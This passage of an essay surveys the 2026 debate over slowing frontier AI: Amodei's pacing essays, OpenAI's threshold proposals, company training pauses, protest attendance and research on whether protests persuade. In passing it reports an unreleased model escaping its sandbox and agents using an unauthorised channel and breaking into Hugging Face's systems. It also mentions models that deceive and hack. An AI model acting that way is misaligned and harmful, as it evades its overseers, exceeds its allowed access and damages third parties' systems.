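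1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that they comply.

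Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. The second and third resemble parts of PauseAI's programme, which also expects companies and countries to slow down only together and calls for inspectors. But Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He also thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because nobody could have used the extra time well. He compared studying the dangers of that period's models to trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

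Amodei's argument is a more careful answer to the students at UCL than the one Altman gave them. Amodei says researchers have plenty to study now because current models can deceive and hack. He may be right about the models, but a pause in 2023 could also have given people time to write laws and build ways to inspect companies, which did not require a deceptive model to examine. In the same essay he accepted that society needs time for public deliberation, so by his own account a pause then would have had some use.

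In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that the benefits are great, and he believed it is possible to build AI safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Only the first of those reasons depends on what others do. If China and every rival laboratory stopped too, Amodei would no longer have to fear an authoritarian lead, but the benefits and his confidence in safety would remain. So his essay does not say whether he would accept the protesters' conditional pause. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes mostly about AI, asked him to say either that an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all the relevant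 parties or that he would oppose even that. The writer Scott Alexander had made the same request. It is close to what Trazzi had asked of Hassabis, and Amodei would lose very little by answering either way.

Reichstadter, by contrast, did get something like the explanation he had demanded. Amodei wrote publicly that not building the technology would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless, so Anthropic had looked for a middle way. But Reichstadter had asked what gave Amodei the right to endanger other people. Amodei came closest to answering this when he said that society must have a say in how the technology is used, which does not settle who agreed that Anthropic should build it.

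### OpenAI's proposals

Altman replied to the first essay the same day, agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier" and promising that OpenAI would give independent evaluators the same access. The next day he added that the companies need not wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed work. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* collected these replies. None of the three offered to halt anything, and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan.

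The commitment on evaluators was the most concrete result of this exchange, but the laboratories soon narrowed it slightly. Mowshowitz wrote that they were giving evaluators some access, but not the full access of an employee, partly to protect the laboratories' intellectual property.

OpenAI's ideas have moved closer to PauseAI's. In October Altman described to his staff three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, proposed that all developers agree not to go beyond a common level of capability until they can monitor their models better. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) stressed that this was a suggestion in an essay and that companies had made no agreement on it. On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's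 president, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become.

Pachocki's plan has the same structure as PauseAI's moratorium, which also draws a line and lets nobody cross it until a condition is met. They differ over three things:

- **The line.** PauseAI would put it at GPT-4, which would undo three years of progress. Pachocki has not fixed a ceiling, but he is looking ahead to more capable models.
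- **The condition.** PauseAI wants proof that a more capable model is safe. Pachocki wants better monitoring, for example a replacement for the current method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. A company could become good at watching a dangerous system without making it safe.
- **The measure.** PauseAI's limit includes the number of calculations used in training, which an inspector can estimate from the chips. One of Pachocki's measures is perplexity, which describes how badly a model predicts the next fragment of a text. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, the logarithm of this figure was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, where lower is better.

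Pachocki thinks that new abilities may appear somewhere between 0.68 and 0.70, though he does not know which ones. Exame pointed out that each laboratory tests on different data, and that training after the main run can make a model more capable without changing its score. Pachocki therefore wants several measures and shared standards for using them. Amodei also prefers capability thresholds to limits on computing power, with a regulator blocking models that pass the thresholds without matching gains in safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* noted that he has not proposed any values. Both companies now accept the idea of a threshold, but neither has said where it should be.

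### The pauses of 2026

Two of the three companies also stopped some training without waiting for their rivals.

OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. It did this after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it during tests. The Indian Express reported that the pause lasted a little more than two weeks, after which OpenAI released the model, GPT-6 Astra, to a limited group. OpenAI later dropped plans to release Astra's successor, which had done worse in safety tests.

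Anthropic postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on security by then. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), the company moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety work, with more than 100 other staff to follow, and began training sensitive models on isolated computers. Smaller research runs continued. Anthropic also held back the general release of new frontier models until it became better at spotting misuse.

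The pauses were a real change for people who had spent three years asking companies to stop training. Two companies had stopped alone and survived, though the industry had usually answered that a company doing so would only let someone less careful take the lead. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. For the same reason, the pauses are little evidence of whether a company could survive a long one.

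The companies' delays also fall well short of what the protesters asked for in other ways. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asked every laboratory to stop for at least six months. Anthropic's planned delay is less than a month and a half, OpenAI's was about two weeks, and each covered only the company's own models. OpenAI and Anthropic also decided for themselves when they had done enough. Amodei presents Anthropic's steps as experiments and does not promise to repeat them.

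Anthropic now waits 14 days before it lets a new model that advances the frontier help with research on later models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days. He could argue that the longer wait is practical only if everyone observes it, which is the protesters' reasoning about a conditional pause.

The protesters were not satisfied. On 17 September, five days after Amodei's first essay, dozens of people marched on OpenAI and Anthropic to ask for a pause and a global treaty, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears*. In October, protesters gathered at OpenAI for a nationwide day of action, which KQED covered in *Freeze AI Now* (2026). Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic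 CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Their proposal is close to Stop AI's demand.

### Did protest cause any of this?

The timing does not suggest that the protests slowed the companies down. Protesters began asking them to slow down in May 2023, and the companies sped up for the next three years. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Exame reported that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 joined the break-in. OpenAI paused training in August, and Amodei published his first essay in September.

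The companies' stated reasons support the same conclusion. Amodei said that AI had begun to speed up its own development since roughly the summer, and he also cited the Hugging Face incident. He worried that a similar swarm might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (Dupré, 2026) reports that OpenAI cited security and alignment concerns for its slowdown. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused Anthropic's delay in November, which put into practice what he had argued in September. The crowd outside his office on 19 November cannot have prompted the delay either, because the company must have been moving engineers and postponing the run before then.

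Executives have obvious reasons not to credit protesters, so these explanations are not conclusive. But if Reichstadter's fast had changed Amodei's mind, some sign of it might have appeared in the following months. In the January essay, Amodei still objected to calls for extreme action that he considered unjustified.

Several other causes fit the dates better than the protests do. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. The signers included Pachocki and Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders. Amodei's essay takes its title from the same phrase and links to the statement. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* noted that a public warning had come from inside Anthropic days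 before the essay, when one of the company's researchers, Jacob Coxon, resigned.

Government pressure explains less of how the companies answered. President Trump rejected a slowdown, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, and a Chinese state newspaper attacked Amodei's plan as a way to preserve American dominance. Amodei proposed embedded evaluators before the White House accord endorsed them. In a 2025 letter, legislators asked Google for better safety reports but did not ask it to slow down.

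Critics suspect a commercial motive because Anthropic was about to sell shares. It raised $81.3 billion in November, the largest flotation ever. Karpf (2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei wanted everyone to slow down while he was winning the race. David Sacks, a technology investor and frequent critic of Amodei, asked why companies needed a government to stop them from doing something they could decide not to do. Protesters had been asking much the same since 2023. The best evidence that Amodei means what he says is that Anthropic delayed its own next model while Google went on releasing new ones, which a wish to protect a lead does not explain.

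The protests may still have influenced the companies indirectly, through employees. Trazzi had expected a hunger strike to start arguments inside the companies, and some DeepMind researchers did talk to him. The employees' statement came ten months later and is based on his main fear, that AI will soon do AI research. But before he sat down outside their office, some DeepMind employees already feared that AI might kill everyone. In the comments published with the statement, several signatories wrote about how fast AI was progressing, and John Schulman of Thinking Machines, another AI company, said it would help to establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. Protesters had also been urging engineers to quit since February 2024, but no public evidence links Coxon's resignation to them.

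The strongest case that the protesters had an effect concerns Hassabis, because no incident had yet forced him to address the subject when he spoke at Davos. Chang's question closely resembled Trazzi's demand, so the strike, which Bloomberg's competitors had covered widely, may have prompted it. She has not said so, and the idea of pausing if others paused was older than the strike. Hassabis told her he was already on record about what he wanted to happen, so at most the strike changed what she asked him, though that would still matter. Stephanie Chan, one of the employees who signed the July statement, named him among the leaders who had publicly supported being able to slow down.

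## Whether the protests had an effect

The protests probably did not slow the companies down directly, but they could still have recruited more protesters or changed what the public thinks.

### Attendance

This table covers protests outside company offices and leaves out the hunger strikes. Organisers have a reason to round their figures up, so those figures are in a separate column.

| Date | Offices | Reporters' count | Organisers' figure |
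|---|---|---|---|
| Friday 19 or Monday 22 May 2023 | Google DeepMind, London | 2 | |
| Monday 12 February 2024 | OpenAI, San Francisco | dozens | |
| Saturday 22 February 2025 | OpenAI, San Francisco | about 35 | 72 signed up |
| Monday 30 June 2025 | Google DeepMind, London | a few dozen | more than 100 expected |
| Saturday 28 February 2026 | OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind, London | about 300 | 500 over the whole day |
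| Tuesday 3 March 2026 | OpenAI, San Francisco | 36 to 75 | |
| Weekend of 21 March 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, San Francisco | | nearly 200 |
| Saturday 11 July 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, San Francisco | 200 to 400 | |
| Thursday 17 September 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic, San Francisco | dozens | |
| Tuesday 20 October 2026 | OpenAI, San Francisco | about two dozen | |
| Saturday 14 November 2026 | OpenAI, San Francisco | about 150 | |
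| Thursday 19 November 2026 | Anthropic, San Francisco | about 36 to more than 100 | |

Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* is the source of the figures for London in June 2025 and February 2026. It called the February march the biggest AI protest yet in Britain. PauseAI organised the march with Pull the Plug, a new British group. Pull the Plug's total of 500 includes people at a public discussion afterwards.

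Trazzi organised the March and July 2026 marches through Stop the AI Race, and called the March one the biggest AI safety protest in American history. Reports of the July march's size varied. Hunter's (2026) *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco* gave no exact figure. Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices* repeated the San Francisco Chronicle's count, and Financial Express put the crowd at about 400. The figure of 150 for 14 November comes from an AFP report on the Greek site Enikos. Trazzi's group had announced rallies in about 20 cities for that day, to ask the American and Chinese presidents for a treaty before they met in Shenzhen.

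Most of the growth in attendance came at weekends. Saturday crowds grew from about 35 to several hundred. Weekday protests drew dozens of people in early 2024 and still drew dozens in September and October 2026, even though OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that July. More people are free on a Saturday, but so are the companies' employees, so the largest marches passed offices where few people were at work. Organisers may need to choose different days depending on whether they want a big crowd or want to persuade engineers.

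The largest weekday crowd in the table gathered on 19 November, when Anthropic's shares began trading. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* reported more than 100 people. UA.News' *US protests target Anthropic after record IPO* cited The Guardian's lower count of about three dozen by 11 a.m., though more may have come later. Members of Stop AI then blocked the entrance, and police arrested about four people. About 30 more people protested at the Nasdaq exchange in New York.

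All of these crowds were small by the standards of mass protest. Stop AI's theory of victory requires about 12 million Americans, roughly 30,000 times the highest count for July 2026.

The later crowds also included many people whose main demand was not a pause. In London, Transformer's reporter met picture-book illustrators who were angry that AI companies had copied their work, and heard repeated complaints about data centres and water. Pull the Plug itself wants citizens' assemblies with legal power to decide how AI develops. The October rally at OpenAI was part of a walkout in 50 cities and campuses led by Irreplaceable, a group founded by climate, civil rights and union organisers, according to KQED. Maxime Fournes of PauseAI told the London crowd that they had all reached the same conclusion, "slow down", but a protester who cares most about water might be satisfied with better cooling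 systems.

PauseAI's recruitment seems to follow the news more than the protests. After the Hugging Face break-in, its weekly volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100. They then reached 681 in the week Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that superintelligence could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The figures come from Guardian reporting, repeated by Formosa Deportiva and in srednja.hr's *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji*. PauseAI also protested in Paris, London and Berlin that week, so some of the 681 may have come through the protests. Earlier protests may also have helped by keeping PauseAI going until people wanted to join it. Signing up takes little effort, though, and the San Francisco march on 17 September, soon after the surge, drew only dozens of people.

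### Evidence on persuasion

There seems to be no published study of how any of these protests affected public opinion. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, wrote in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal on Manifund, that "virtually no empirical research exists" on mobilising people around AI governance. It proposed a survey experiment with about 1,600 people in eight groups to test messages about harms such as job losses, AI warfare and extinction. The survey would compare how many people in each group said they would act, or did something such as signing a petition.

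That design would put at most about 200 people in each group. If around half of them signed, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to ten percentage points between two groups, so the experiment would reliably detect only large differences between messages.

Transformer reported an early Social Change Lab finding that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat, but gave no sample or effect size. If the finding holds up, Elmore chose well in February 2024 when she added OpenAI's military work to her demands. But the people Transformer asked at the London march about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had not been following it, although it had dominated the week's headlines, so military use of AI may not have been what brought them to the protest.

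The most direct evidence that people can change their minds about extinction from AI is a survey of the audience at a Harvard book event on the subject, which included a two-sided conversation. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median estimate of the risk from advanced AI developed unimpeded rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it. Afterwards, 96% of those who answered agreed that the risk should be a global priority. People who knew less about the subject beforehand changed their estimates more.

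These are big shifts, but the study had no control group, and people who attend such a talk are unusually interested in the subject. They answered the second survey after hearing the case made at length, which is very different from seeing a placard on the way to work. The result is therefore better evidence for holding public meetings than for protesting at offices.

Persuasion may not be the protesters' main problem, because most Americans surveyed in 2023, when protests at company offices had barely begun, already supported a ban. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) found that 62.9% of an American sample that year supported banning AGI smarter than humans. In the same sample, 72.3% supported banning robot-human hybrids, which few people have probably thought hard about, so the answers may mostly show that people are ready to forbid technology that sounds sinister.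 People who support a ban in a survey may also never sign a petition or change their vote because of AI.

More recent British research suggests that opinions are firmer now. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report*, which surveyed 2,774 adults and tested five policy messages, concluded that the public had already formed strong and largely protective views. But opinion can still move in the companies' favour. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment on a representative sample of 2,142 Americans, in which reading a positive message about AI's effect on the environment reduced support for regulation and increased support for subsidising AI adoption. The companies can afford to spread such messages much more widely than the protesters can spread theirs.

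Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, blamed the lack of a sustained movement on the message about extinction. They argued that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and struggle to connect extinction to their own lives. The 681 sign-ups after Coxon's warning are evidence against this, since his message was about as apocalyptic as possible. But he was an insider giving up his job, and people may have responded to that more than to his prediction. If so, a protester making the same prediction would have drawn far fewer sign-ups.

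### What larger protests achieved

*Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States* followed 14 movements between 2017 and 2022, on subjects including gun control, immigration and the environment. It compared online activity, policy views and voting intentions before and after each movement began, and compared places with more and less intense protest. Most of the movements prompted a lot of online activity but had at best modest effects on opinion. Black Lives Matter may have influenced voters, but the estimated effects of most of the others were so close to zero that the researchers could rule out large ones. These results are discouraging for a campaign whose biggest marches drew a few hundred people.

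Evidence from climate protests is slightly more encouraging. Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) describes a study by Brehm and Gruhl, which found that Germans were 1.2% more likely to report concern about the climate in the 14 days after a protest. The effect is small, and the fund has an interest in such results because it pays for climate activism.

Polls taken before and after a protest are weaker evidence. A critic quoted in *Protest movements*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the research, argued that people asked about a cause just after a famous protest may give the answer they think the pollster wants. The critic also warned against counting statistically significant results, because about fifty of every thousand studies of something that has no effect would still pass the usual test.

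None of this transfers neatly to protests about AI:

- Germany's climate marches were often enormous and had wide coverage. Most people in San Francisco probably never heard about two dozen protesters at OpenAI on a Tuesday.
- Climate change was already familiar when the marches began. An unfamiliar subject might leave more room for persuasion, as the Harvard survey suggests, or people might dismiss it as science fiction.
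- Some movements matter mainly through elections. According to Weinberg, in *Will the AI backlash spill into the streets?*, a wave of liberal protest in a congressional district can raise the Democrat's share of the vote by about 2% and cut the Republican's by 6%. Worry about AI does not belong to one party, so it is unclear which candidate would gain. Weinberg considered the record of protests in changing policy directly to be mixed.

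### The radical flank effect

Stop AI might affect PauseAI's prospects even if it persuades nobody of its own position. Sociologists use the term "radical flank effect" for the influence of a movement's extreme members on how people see its moderate ones, which can help or hurt the moderates. PauseAI's proposed treaty with inspectors may look modest next to Stop AI's demand to destroy every model as capable as GPT-4. But people who see that Stop AI has chained a door shut may decide that everybody who protests against AI is a menace.

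The closest evidence for the helpful version also comes from climate protest. In November 2022 Just Stop Oil repeatedly stopped traffic on the M25 motorway around London. Markus Ostarek of Social Change Lab and his colleagues surveyed about 1,400 people before and after, and reported in Nature Sustainability that people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. This is a correlation, and someone who had started reading more climate news would have noticed both organisations.

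Disruptive protest has a worse record of winning support for the cause itself. In three experiments on other movements, extreme tactics such as blocking traffic and damaging property attracted publicity but lowered support, because people identified less with the protesters. Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* found that disruptive animal rights protests may make people less willing to help animals in the short term, though other research by the group suggested that the backlash fades. Rogers, Özden and colleagues found mixed results after activists disrupted the 2023 Grand National horse race, including a large rise in public attention to the subject.

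How people judge a tactic also depends on who uses it. In a survey experiment in the Netherlands, De Kleer, De Vries and van Teutem found that the same protest action won more support when the protesters opposed environmental policy than when they favoured it. It is unclear which group the public would treat AI protesters more like. Their goal is popular, which may help, but many climate protesters also have a popular goal.

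A radical group can help a moderate one only if people can tell them apart, and PauseAI has had trouble with this. A commenter on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* argued that even PauseAI and PauseAI US share one reputation, and that no disclaimer would separate them unless one changed its name. Stop AI's name is also similar. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house. Goldman's article about groups facing questions after the attack covered PauseAI and Stop AI together, although PauseAI had broken with Stop AI's founders long before.

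In the same article, the critic Nirit Weiss-Blatt blamed apocalyptic talk, as others had after the threats attributed to Kirchner. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, cautioned against lumping violent groups together with people who want regulation or a pause. Lubrano's distinction is right, but PauseAI still has to explain it whenever someone attacks a target connected with AI.

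The moderates fared better in the protests on 19 November 2026. Coxon and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, came to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to design more capable AI. Stop AI's blockade came later in the day. IBTimes UK gave most of its article to the researchers and their argument, and only a short paragraph to the arrests.

### The dispute over strategy

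People who agree that AI could be catastrophic disagree about whether to protest. *Go Mobilize*, which compares AI protests with the campaigns against genetically modified crops, makes a good case for protesting. Small protests against those crops got far more coverage than their size would suggest, and so have protests about AI. In Europe, sudden events then turned public opinion quickly and helped to bring in stricter rules. On this view, the purpose of a small protest is to have organisers, contacts and a clear demand ready before such an event. The Hugging Face break-in may have been one, and PauseAI was already in place to take on the people who volunteered afterwards.

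*Go Mobilize* argued that the main obstacle was a lack of politicians who took extinction seriously. It also argued that campaigns aimed at the companies were unlikely to stop AI, because AI developers care less about short-term profit than biotechnology firms do.

Some people who share the protesters' worry would rather focus on persuading officials. According to Longterm Wiki, an unsigned reference site with limited authority, they argue that mass campaigns are expensive, public opinion often fails to become policy, and policymakers can act sooner. The 2023 polls fit this view, since a majority said they wanted a ban and none followed.

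The protesters can instead take the same polls as evidence that governments ignored the majority because nobody had organised it. Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* (June 2025) complained that no movement was holding AI to account, despite everything the technology was changing. Aleesa Carbo, an AI researcher at the July 2026 march, told the San Francisco Chronicle that demonstrations alone might not be enough, but could prompt people to contact their representatives. This modest claim is probably the easiest to defend, since legislators notice letters from voters.

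Lobbying has gathered more named supporters than any protest outside an office. IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament* reports that the campaign group ControlAI claims support from more than 100 British parliamentarians for stronger safeguards on advanced AI, while PauseAI's letter to Hassabis had 63 signatories. But politicians risk little by signing such statements, and in March 2026 Transformer observed that Britain and the United States still lacked even the most basic AI regulation.

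Other people favour working from inside the companies, and their best precedent is Project Maven, a Pentagon contract under which Google's AI analysed drone footage. After its staff protested, Google announced in June 2018 that it would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019, then published principles that ruled out designing AI for weapons. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), a study of public disputes over AI, includes both this case and Reichstadter's fast. No protest by PauseAI or Stop AI has won anything comparable. Employees have more leverage because a company needs their work, whereas it can ignore a protester outside its offices for a month.

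The victory did not last, and by February 2026 Google was among the AI companies with Defense Department contracts. Pressure from inside a company also depends on employees who object, and Krueger, the founder of Evitable, doubted that the November protest would persuade many at Anthropic. He said some had "really drunk the Kool-Aid".

People can work at an AI company and later protest outside it, so the two are not really alternatives. By November, Coxon was outside his former employer's office, telling reporters that "the companies are the problem" and that slowing AI was now more a political matter than a technical one. His warning carried weight because of where he had worked, and the protesters gave him a place to repeat it.

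The activists also disagree about breaking the law and disrupting events. Pull the Plug, which has about 300 members, favours direct action. In September 2026 one member stood on a chair at an AI conference in London and made a speech that got 153,000 likes on Instagram and a mention in The Washington Post. Others later burst into a hotel dinner where an Nvidia executive was speaking. Emma, a 28-year-old bartender who filmed the interruption, told The Guardian that she wanted to show people they did not have to feel powerless. Her argument has some merit, because many people who fear AI think nothing they do will matter. Stop AI made a similar case for its blockades.

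Fournes called such direct action "extremely counterproductive". He expected it to trigger an "immune response" from the rest of society and let the companies dismiss the whole movement as criminal. The experiments on extreme tactics support his view of the short-term effects. His opponents can reply that lawful marches have not won a pause either and get less attention. But attention has not yet brought Pull the Plug many members. By October, it had about one member for every 500 likes its conference speech received.

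The groups have still worked together since the split. PauseAI organised the February march in London with Pull the Plug, which gave it a far larger crowd than it had at its Google DeepMind protest eight months earlier. Lawful groups can cooperate with disruptive ones this way and keep their own rules, but critics may then confuse the two more easily.

Hunger strikes have continued. Shortly after Anthropic went public, Elliot Callender began one outside its San Francisco office over recursive self-improvement, and a second protester joined him, according to Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*. Callender said it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if he had to go 40 days or more, and planned to protest at OpenAI next. Critics of the 2025 strikes had feared such imitation. Trazzi has moved on to organising lawful marches.
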